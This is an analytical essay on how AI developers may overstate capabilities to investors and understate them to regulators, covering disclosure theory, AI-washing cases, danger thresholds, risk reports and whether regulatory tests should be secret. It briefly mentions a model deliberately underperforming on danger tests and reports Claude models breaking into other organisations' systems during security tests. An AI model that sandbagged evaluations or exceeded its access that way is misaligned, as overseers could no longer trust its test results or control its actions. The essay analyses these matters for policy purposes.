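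An AI adoption rate depends on whether it counts firms or workers, and on which firms the survey reaches. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 90 have 5 employees each and 10 have 500 each. If nine of the small firms and six of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 15% of firms. But those 15 firms employ 3,045 of the 5,450 workers, or 56%. A survey of only the large firms would find a rate of 60%. None of these figures measures how many workers use AI themselves, or how often, because a firm where one accountant tries a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated all its customer service.

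The Census Bureau's old and new questions are therefore both defensible, as long as readers don't compare answers to one with answers to the other. The change in questions wasn't gaming, since the Bureau gains nothing from a higher figure. The survey would be harder to trust if firms received subsidies based on adoption rates, because almost any firm could truthfully say yes after using a chatbot once.

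### AI-written code and AI-led research

AI companies also publish measures of how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is a share of code rather than of engineering work, which also includes deciding what to build, reviewing the result and finding out why a system failed. Those tasks may take most of an engineer's day and add few lines of code.

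Anthropic also said that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If its engineers wrote all their own code in 2024 and still write just as much, Claude would be responsible for 44 parts in 45, or about 98%, without having replaced any of their code. If the total had stayed at its 2024 level, the same 98% would mean that engineers had almost stopped writing code. The percentage alone doesn't show which of these happened, and extra code is not always useful. A company that wanted a higher share could get one by letting its model write longer programs.

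Anthropic's estimate for research is more ambitious and relies more on judgment. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and a small change in how the rater distinguishes leading from helping could reclassify many tasks.

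The figure depends on how tasks are weighted as well as how they are rated. Suppose a company divides its research into 100 tasks and its model leads 26 of them. If those 26 would each take a person one hour and the other 74 would each take four hours, the model leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours. Weighting tasks by their importance to the final result could lower the figure further, or raise it if one of the model's tasks produced a very good idea.

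These caveats cast more doubt on the level in either month than on the rise from February to August. If Anthropic used the same method both times, a change in definition can't explain the rise, although a new version of the rating model might explain some of it.

The research figure also matters to the company's valuation. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A high proportion of AI-led research therefore supports the case for buying the company's shares, but it could also worry a regulator that development is outrunning human oversight. Outsiders could test the figure by asking researchers from another organisation to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. They would need access to confidential work, but even a few hundred tasks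 would be enough to show whether people and the model agree on who led them.

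## Why would a company overstate to investors and understate to regulators?

Many claims about AI models, like Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, can both attract investors and worry regulators. A developer that is raising money wants investors to believe its model can do expert work or help build its own successor. Regulators may respond to the same abilities with extra duties or limits on release, so the developer wants them to think the model is less capable, or at least well controlled.

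A company can tell investors that its model is very capable and tell regulators that its safeguards keep it safe, and both may be true. The two messages conflict most when the same fact would please investors and worry regulators, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### When silence counts as bad news

If outsiders can check a claim, companies may reveal the truth even when no law requires it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now called unraveling, in 1981. Suppose an auditor has measured the reliability of three developers' models, and the results make the companies worth $90 million, $60 million and $30 million. Each developer can publish its result or stay silent, but can't fake it. If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, $60 million, so the best developer publishes. Investors then know that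 the other two are worth $45 million on average, so the middle one publishes too. Investors can now infer that the silent developer has the worst result.

Now suppose that publishing costs $20 million, perhaps because the result would help competitors. The best developer still publishes, because $70 million is more than $60 million. The middle one would be left with $40 million if it published but is worth $45 million if it doesn't, so it stays silent, and investors can't distinguish it from the worst.

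AI developers do have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence was more worrying than what was published.

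Unraveling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. A high score on a hacking test may please investors and alarm regulators. A developer that keeps its score secret could be hiding a weak model from investors or a strong one from regulators.

### Speaking to both audiences at once

Outsiders can't check many of the claims that developers make. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost nothing to make, can't be verified and don't bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a speaker who knows something that two listeners don't, when each listener's response affects the speaker. In one example, whatever its profits, a firm wants a high rating from the agencies that grade its bonds and low wage demands from its union. If the firm speaks to each privately, the agencies shouldn't believe a claim that profits are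 high, and the union shouldn't believe a claim that they are low. If it has to make the same claim to both, it may tell the truth.

The table applies their model to an AI developer, with invented amounts.

| | If the model is strong | If the model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when investors believe it is strong | $100 million | $30 million |
| Cost when regulators believe it is strong | $50 million | $50 million |
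| Net result of publicly claiming it is strong | +$50 million | −$20 million |
| Net result of publicly claiming it is weak | 0 | 0 |

Investors' belief that a model is strong is worth less to the developer if the model is weak, because customers will soon find out what it can do. It is still worth something, so in private a developer would tell investors that its model is strong whether or not this is true. It would always tell regulators that the model is weak, so neither audience learns anything. In public, where both audiences hear the same claim, the developer of a strong model gains $50 million by calling it strong, while the developer of a weak one would lose $20 million by doing so. Both therefore tell the truth and both audiences can believe them, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

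With these gains, a public claim is credible only if the regulators' reaction costs the developer between $30 million and $100 million. If it costs less, developers of weak models will also claim to have strong ones, and if it costs more, developers of strong models will claim to have weak ones. Paperwork and incident reports probably cost a large developer very little compared with the potential gain from investors. Exaggeration is therefore likely to be more common than understatement in public statements, unless regulators can seriously delay or restrict a release.

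A developer may prefer to say nothing even when a public statement would be credible. Suppose investors are so afraid of missing out that they fund the company unless they learn that its model is weak, while regulators leave it alone unless they learn that the model is strong. By staying silent, the developer of a strong model then gets $100 million instead of $50 million, and the developer of a weak one gets $30 million instead of nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who may keep both at the firm by not revealing which of them will get it.

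Private statements can be more honest than public ones. People who write letters of recommendation may be less frank if the candidate will read them, and a developer might confidentially admit to an official a weakness it would never publish. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, private talk with both audiences can be credible only if public talk is credible too. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three kinds of speaker instead of two and finds cases where this no longer holds. Battaglini and Makarov's experiment in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* gives some support to the broader idea that the audiences affect each other. It found that adding a second listener changed how the speaker and the first listener communicated.

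The theory applies to claims about capability and danger, but not directly to a reported compute figure, because the figure itself can trigger legal duties. Farrell and Gibbons make the same distinction for taxable profits. During the inflation of the 1970s, American firms could lower their taxes by assuming they sold their newest and most expensive inventory first. Many kept assuming they sold the oldest first, which raised their reported profits and their tax bills, perhaps because they wanted to impress the stock market. Some AI developers might likewise accept extra duties to look more advanced.

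### False claims about AI to investors

American authorities have brought several cases over "AI-washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had advertised that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not done so, but later made similar claims to the public. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not support the claim. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

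In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the software removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help.

The case of Nate, a shopping app, involved far more of investors' money. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. Prosecutors charged him in April 2025, alleging that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand. They also alleged that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff the data was a trade secret. Honest companies also withhold data to protect trade secrets, so secrecy alone doesn't show that a company is hiding a bad result,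 and this weakens unraveling.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has acted against companies for making similar claims to customers. In August 2025 it sued Air AI over its marketing to small businesses, including claims that the company's software could replace human sales staff.

These cases show that some companies overstate their use of AI when seeking money. None involved a frontier developer, and most depended on simple facts, such as whether a person or a program had placed an order. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had lied when it called a real model a breakthrough.

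### Deciding that a model is below a danger threshold

Large developers have safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. To show that a model is below such a threshold, a developer typically gives it tasks that should be easier than the dangerous activity. If the model fails them, the developer concludes that it couldn't carry out the dangerous activity either. This conclusion depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability.

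Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on a simulated network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail. With 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. Better tools, a longer time limit or training on similar tasks could raise the success rate further. Developers put this kind of effort into launch benchmarks because a higher score helps sales. They have less reason to do so in a danger test, where a higher score brings the model closer to the threshold. A model might also deliberately underperform, which would make the result too low even if the developer had made every effort.

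Testing too early can also lead people to underestimate a model. Testers tried an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, before Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the early version close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and the April version well ahead. Someone who relied on the first results would have underestimated the version released in April.

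But some developers give their models several attempts at a task, which makes the tests less likely to understate what the models can do. OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic allows eight attempts on a benchmark of flawed financial programs. None of this evidence shows that a developer has deliberately tested a model badly to keep it below a threshold.

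The best-documented case of possible understatement concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

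METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes this threshold, collects the evidence and decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also updated the threshold since its previous report.

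METR's assessment in the autumn is consistent with both readings. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then account for a factor of roughly 1.7 (80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7). Anthropic's "not yet" may well have been correct, but it left out how uncertain the company was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's assessment as "around twice as quickly". When an estimate is this close to a round number, a speaker can place it on whichever side suits the audience without saying anything clearly false.

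### A risk report that was too reassuring

Anthropic also assesses the risk from misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

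Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions therefore made the company look safer, whatever the reason for them. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, so it probably wasn't making an all-out effort to hide bad news.

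METR's reason for agreeing would also be awkward in a sales pitch. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, each improvement the company announces to investors weakens that reassurance.

Anthropic did report some bad news in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. It was also less confident than before in its "low" rating for automated research, because its best task-based tests had become too easy. Once a model passes every task in a test, the developer can no longer use failures to show that the model is below a threshold and must rely more on judgment.

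Anthropic was less candid with lawmakers about incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts criticism of a letter in which the company told Congress that the cause was a faulty test setup rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled it better. The test setup did have a fault, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation but had been connected to the internet by mistake.

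Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three such incidents and missed a fourth. The company found the fourth in August, only because it was preparing to show transcripts to METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first count was too low because the search was incomplete, and nothing published suggests that Anthropic intended this.

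### Why advertise a dangerous model?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and let selected organisations use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The warning also advertised the model, because a model that can outdo security experts is an impressive product. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to publicise danger as well as a reason to understate it.

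Some people suspected that it was mostly an advertisement. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the claims sounded overhyped and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Restricting access may reduce the danger, but it also makes it harder to check whether the model is as dangerous as claimed.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that it supported part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also called Mythos Preview a step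 up. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts at one simulated attack, while every other model failed all ten.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much searching with them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools.

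Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model, which makes its warning more credible. Amodei lists the delay among the safety measures that cost the company most. Mowshowitz accepts that the listed measures were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. In the table's terms, Anthropic behaved like the developer of a strong model that accepts regulators' attention because convincing investors is worth more to it.

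### Can a safety-minded company gain from admitting danger?

Some companies may want regulators to consider their models dangerous. Warning of danger can attract employees and customers who care about safety, and it can build support for rules that a large company can afford to follow more easily than its smaller rivals. Amodei gives a less cynical reason. He says a leading developer can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, which he calls a "race to the top". He points out that Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and argued for a stronger version, when AI regulation was very unpopular.

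If this is right, the second row of the table changes sign. Suppose regulators' belief that a model is strong brings the developer $10 million instead of costing it $50 million. The developer of a weak model would then gain $40 million by publicly claiming it was strong. Regulators would have to discount warnings as well as reassurances, because they and investors would both reward the same exaggeration.

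The objection is more convincing for general warnings about AI than for an admission that a particular model has crossed a threshold. A general warning has few consequences for the company, but an admission can oblige it to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards, and gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic warns about AI more loudly than most developers, yet its public report still put the speed-up from AI just below the threshold of 2, which was convenient for the company. A reputation for safety may make a company more candid, but it also gives the company more to lose from admitting a failure.

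### Securities law and the FTC

Legal liability can make false statements expensive. Under American securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something needed to make it accurate. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The document is also public, so regulators can read the same account of the company's models and risks as investors.

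Companies protect themselves by listing every risk they can think of. Readers therefore learn little about a particular model from a warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm, because a cautious lawyer would include it whether or not the model was dangerous. A specific claim, such as the result of a danger test, is more informative and riskier to get wrong. Shareholders in a publicly traded developer could also sue over a misleading risk report if a later incident caused the share price to fall. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption would often cover an optimistic judgment about a borderline result.

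The FTC's investigation could expose differences in what companies tell different audiences. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, according to an unnamed source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). With both sets of documents, investigators can compare a company's advertisements with what its staff knew at the time.

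The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, not errors in danger thresholds, and its subpoenas are not evidence that either company deceived anyone. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation began amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. The investigation could encourage developers to disclose the next incident promptly. It could also lead their lawyers to advise them to write down and publish less, particularly if the companies that investigated themselves most thoroughly end up supplying the most evidence against themselves.

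## Should the trigger be public or secret?

Regulators choose how much to tell developers about the tests and thresholds they use. A developer that knows exactly what officials will measure can prepare for the measurement without making its model any safer, but one that knows nothing about it can't tell what the law requires.

Officials can hide some parts of a trigger and publish the rest. In the earlier example, a law requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks.

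| What officials could hide | How a developer could exploit it if public | What a developer would lose if secret |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator (hacking ability) | Neglect every other danger | The chance to prepare for the right danger |
| The threshold (40%) | Bring the score down to 39% | Knowing whether the extra duties apply |
| The test items (the tasks) | Train the model to fail those tasks | The chance to point out faulty tasks |
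| The timing (the date of the test) | Tighten safeguards for that day only | Time to get staff and computers ready |

An argument for hiding one part of a trigger may not apply to the other parts. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the date. Tax authorities publish their rates but don't announce whose returns they will audit.

### Could a compute threshold be secret?

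A compute threshold has no test items to hide, and developers measure their own compute. In the EU, they must notify the Commission when a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which they couldn't do without knowing the threshold. To keep it secret, the Commission would have to collect compute figures from every developer and decide privately which models exceeded it.

Keeping the exact threshold secret would reduce bunching, but many developers would cut their training runs slightly instead of a few cutting theirs a lot. Suppose developers knew only that the threshold was between 10^25 and 2×10^25 FLOP, with every value equally likely, and that, as in the earlier bunching example, crossing it costs $5 million and k is $200 million. A developer that preferred a run of 1.5×10^25 FLOP would cut it by about 3.5%, since cutting further would cost more than it saved in expected duties. With a public threshold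 of 10^25, the same developer would not cut its run at all, but one planning 1.2×10^25 FLOP would cut its run by 17%.

The threshold probably wouldn't stay secret, though. If officials imposed duties on a model trained with 1.3×10^25 FLOP but not on one trained with 1.2×10^25, anyone who knew both figures could place the threshold within about 8%. Large developers with several models near the threshold would find out first, while a newcomer might have to guess. That is hard to justify when nobody has yet observed in AI the kind of bunching that secrecy is meant to prevent.

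### When to announce a check

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compares school exams to police patrols. A police force can't watch every mile of road. If it announces where its officers are, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If it keeps their locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that a fine is too unlikely to matter and slow down nowhere. He concludes that the best policy depends on how hard it is for people to comply and how expensive it is to monitor them.

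The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator that worries about ten dangerous abilities but can check a developer's safeguards against only two. Suppose each safeguard costs $1 million, and the developer pays a penalty for each missing one that the regulator finds. If the regulator picks two abilities in secret, each of the ten has a 20% chance of being checked. If it announces a shortlist of five and then picks two of them, the chance is 40% for those five and zero for the rest. The table shows how many safeguards a developer would install if it cared only about expected cost.

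| Penalty per missing safeguard | Secret choice from all ten | Announced shortlist of five | Both checks announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| $3 million | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| $2 million | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a $10 million penalty, the secret check has an expected cost of $2 million per missing safeguard, so the developer installs all ten. With a $3 million penalty, the expected cost falls to $600,000 and the developer risks the penalty instead. The shortlist raises that cost to $1.2 million for five of the abilities. With a $2 million penalty, only a check that is certain to happen is enough to make the developer install a safeguard.

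Secrecy therefore needs large penalties or frequent checks. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so a 20% chance of paying it would deter a developer only if compliance cost less than $200,000. The same chance of a €15 million fine in the EU has an expected cost of €3 million. (Bad publicity could add to both.)

Lazear also finds that students who struggle to learn should be told exactly what the test requires. The equivalent in AI might be a small company for which each safeguard costs $4 million. It would ignore the secret check even with a $10 million penalty, but would install the two safeguards if the regulator named them.

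The table also applies to timing if the ten abilities are replaced with ten months. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance. If a 20% chance of a check every month deters no developers, a 40% chance in half the months might deter them in those months, provided they know a crackdown is under way.

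But Lazear's argument for announcing checks doesn't apply to test questions about dangerous abilities. Drivers who slow down only near the police still make that stretch of road safer, and pupils who study only the announced material still learn something. A developer that trains its model to refuse 200 published questions about pathogens has achieved very little, because an attacker can ask a different one.

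### Hiding how much each test counts

A regulator could also publish its indicators but hide their weights. Suppose a developer has $10 million to improve its safeguards, and each million buys either 10 points on a fraud test or 8 points on a biological test. If the regulator announces that it will average the two scores, the developer spends everything on fraud. It scores 100 on the fraud test and 0 on the biological test, for an average of 50. Splitting the money to equalize the scores would have earned about 44 on each.

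Now suppose the regulator will toss a coin, after the developer has spent the money, to decide which test counts. Concentrating on the fraud test gives the developer an even chance of scoring 100 or 0, while a balanced effort guarantees 44. A developer that can't risk a zero will choose the balanced effort.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models schemes of this kind. In the model, an employee knows which of two tasks is easier for him, but his employer does not. If the employer publishes the weight each task carries in pay, it can't get employees of both types to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. Random weights can solve this problem, but they make pay riskier for the employee, so the employer has to pay more.

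Some published scheme is always better than a secret one if the employee has no private knowledge about his costs, if he is not sufficiently averse to risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. AI developers know more about their costs than regulators do, and a regulator worried about both fraud and pathogens wants balance. Developers' attitude to risk is less clear. A rich company with many products may be able to absorb one bad result, while a company that needs a successful release to raise money can't. Regulators also don't pay developers for bearing risk, so the risk might instead deter developers from building useful models.

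American law schools show how published weights invite gaming. The magazine U.S. News ranked them by a public formula that included students' entrance scores and graduates' employment. Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that schools cut the number of full-time students to raise the median entrance score and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. U.S. News later said it intended to be less open about important details of its method.

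### The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test models

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has had to weigh the same arguments for its annual stress test. The test uses 21 models to simulate a severe recession, and the result helps determine how much capital each large bank must hold. Until 2019, the Federal Reserve gave the public only a general description of these models. It then published a list of key variables and some sample loss rates. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) released the equations and coefficients and proposed to publish them every year, with public comment on the recession scenarios and on any major change to the models. The board approved the reforms by six votes to one in September 2026, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026).

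Bank trade groups had sued for disclosure in December 2024, arguing that the undisclosed stress test models violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules, according to a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. A bank that doesn't know how regulators calculate its capital requirement can't plan for it or challenge a mistake.

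Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objects that keeping the models secret also prevents anyone from independently verifying their accuracy. The Federal Reserve adds that publication gives every bank equal access to the method. Without publication, a bank that hires former supervisors may know more about the models than one that doesn't.

Secrecy can also discourage useful activity. Suppose a bank is considering loans to small businesses but doesn't know whether the regulator's secret model assumes losses of 5% or 15% on them. If the bank would fail the test at 15%, it may refuse to lend even though the model uses 5%. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) studies this trade-off between gaming and excessive caution. A regulator can keep the model secret and fix the excessive caution by making the test easier, but the paper shows that some disclosure may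 still be better, for example when capital shortfalls do relatively little harm. By the same logic, secrecy would be easier to justify in a test of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons than in a test for milder harms.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cast the only vote against the reforms. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If they all do so, they will be exposed to the same danger. He also thinks public comment will push the models' loss estimates only downward, because banks will complain about models that overstate their losses and stay silent about models that understate them. That weakens the argument that publication exposes errors, since the banks, which have the most expertise, would report only the errors that overstate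 losses.

Barr saw signs of the ratchet before any comments had arrived. The same proposal's changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

Barr also predicted that consultation would make the test slow to adapt. In February 2026, the board left banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 while it worked on the reforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr called this the stagnation he had warned about. The delay could also be a one-time effect of switching systems.

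Nobody knows yet how much publishing the models will increase gaming. Barr complained that the Federal Reserve admitted gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, thinks the worry is misplaced or greatly exaggerated. Because of the freeze, banks had little to gain from gaming the 2026 test, so the first useful evidence will come later.

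The Federal Reserve kept some secrecy. Its stress test uses each bank's balance sheet from a set date, which the 2025 proposal would move from 31 December to 30 September, before the yearly scenarios come out. Banks would then see the scenarios too late to change the balance sheet being tested. The drawback is that the balance sheet would be three months older.

The test also subjects large trading banks to a sudden market crash, and the proposal let officials choose the crash date from a full year instead of five months. A bank might briefly sell its riskiest positions around a date it can guess, but doing so all year would mean giving up the business. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article on the vote, that the final rules largely follow the proposal and that these banks will face two simulated market crashes a year, with the worse result counting. The Federal Reserve published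 its models but made the timing harder to exploit.

### What AI regulators should publish

The EU, California and New York all publish their compute thresholds, as they should. Regulators have more choice with tests for dangerous abilities, because they can publish the pass mark and keep the questions private.

If the test questions are private, regulators can publish the pass mark and still prevent much of the gaming that a secret pass mark would prevent. Suppose a developer knows that stronger safeguards become compulsory at 40%, but has to predict its model's score from similar questions of its own. If its prediction has a standard error of 5 points, the developer must aim for about 32% to be 95% sure of staying below 40%. With the real questions, it could aim for 39%. Publishing the pass mark also lets outsiders see whether officials treat every company alike.

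Regulators should also publish the full list of dangerous abilities they may test, since developers can't build safeguards against a danger they haven't been told about. Regulators could still keep secret which abilities they will test in a particular round. This approach would work best for large developers facing heavy penalties. Small companies might need a shorter list.

Some government tests of dangerous AI abilities already keep their questions private. This prevents gaming and avoids giving criminals useful information, because a good exam on how to make a pathogen more dangerous is partly a set of instructions. Publishing a compute threshold or the Federal Reserve's equations carries no similar risk.

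The main drawback of a secret test is that errors can go undetected. OpenAI could find the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had access to them. A secret government test could be just as flawed. Officials can reduce this risk by letting independent experts inspect the questions confidentially, but a few cleared experts will probably find fewer errors than thousands of users would.

Private questions can also leak during testing, because a developer may be able to record them if officials run them on its servers. The companies that release the most models would then see the most questions, much as Google and OpenAI received a large share of the requests on Chatbot Arena. Testing on government computers would prevent this, but the developer would have to agree to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

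Surprise tests are difficult before a release because the developer decides when the model is ready and which version to submit. It could submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. Meta did something comparable when it entered a special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Regulators could respond by testing the version on sale unannounced, through ordinary customer accounts. These tests would cost little, but they would come too late to prevent harm in the first days after a release.

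### Approval before release in the United States

Whether the trigger is public matters most when officials can stop a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress that would give the federal government this power. They write that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. They don't mention any published criteria for the administration's approvals.

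If a developer doesn't know the criteria, it can't tell whether a refusal means it should fix the model, test it again or give up. Its competitors can't tell whether officials held them to the same standard. Companies with good contacts in government may learn informally what officials want, and officials can favour a company without anyone noticing.

The proposals would also affect how easily officials could keep test questions private. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where surprise checks would be easier but so would leaks. The MONITOR Act and a third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations for testing, so more people outside government would know the questions.

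If officials blocked a model's release, its developer could argue, as the banks did, that an agency shouldn't impose large costs by a method it won't disclose. Publishing the criteria would answer part of that complaint, but the developer could still demand to see the questions its model had failed. Officials might then have to choose between revealing the questions to defend their decision in court and keeping them secret so that the test remains usable for the next model.

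## Should a trigger be a fixed number or a judgment?

Officials can choose how exact to make the criteria they publish. A law can put extra duties on the developer of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or of any model that poses a serious risk to the public. Lawyers call the first test a bright-line rule, because anyone who knows the compute figure can apply it without judgment. The second is a standard, which officials have to interpret for each model.

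### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the best-known economic analysis of this choice. He sees the main difference as one of timing. Legislators work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, which usually makes it more expensive to create. A standard is cheaper to write, but companies have to pay for advice about what it means, and officials have to work that out whenever they apply it. A rule is therefore the better choice if officials will use it often enough:

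break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule / extra cost of applying the standard to one case

Suppose a compute threshold costs $3 million to research and write, and $20,000 to apply to each model. A standard costs $500,000 to write but $270,000 to apply to each model, because experts have to examine the model. The threshold costs $2.5 million more to write but $250,000 less per model, so the two cost the same at 10 models. For 165 models, the threshold costs $6.3 million in total and the standard about $45 million.

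AI complicates this because thresholds go out of date. If only eight models a year come up for review and officials have to redo the research every year, the rule costs $3.16 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for the standard once it is written. The choice therefore depends on how often officials use a rule before they have to replace it.

Kaplow also argues that people follow a law more closely when they can easily find out how it applies to them. A startup can estimate its training compute in an afternoon but would struggle to predict what an official will consider a serious risk. But a fixed number will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and an official with discretion could correct both mistakes.

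### Adjusting the number or arguing the case

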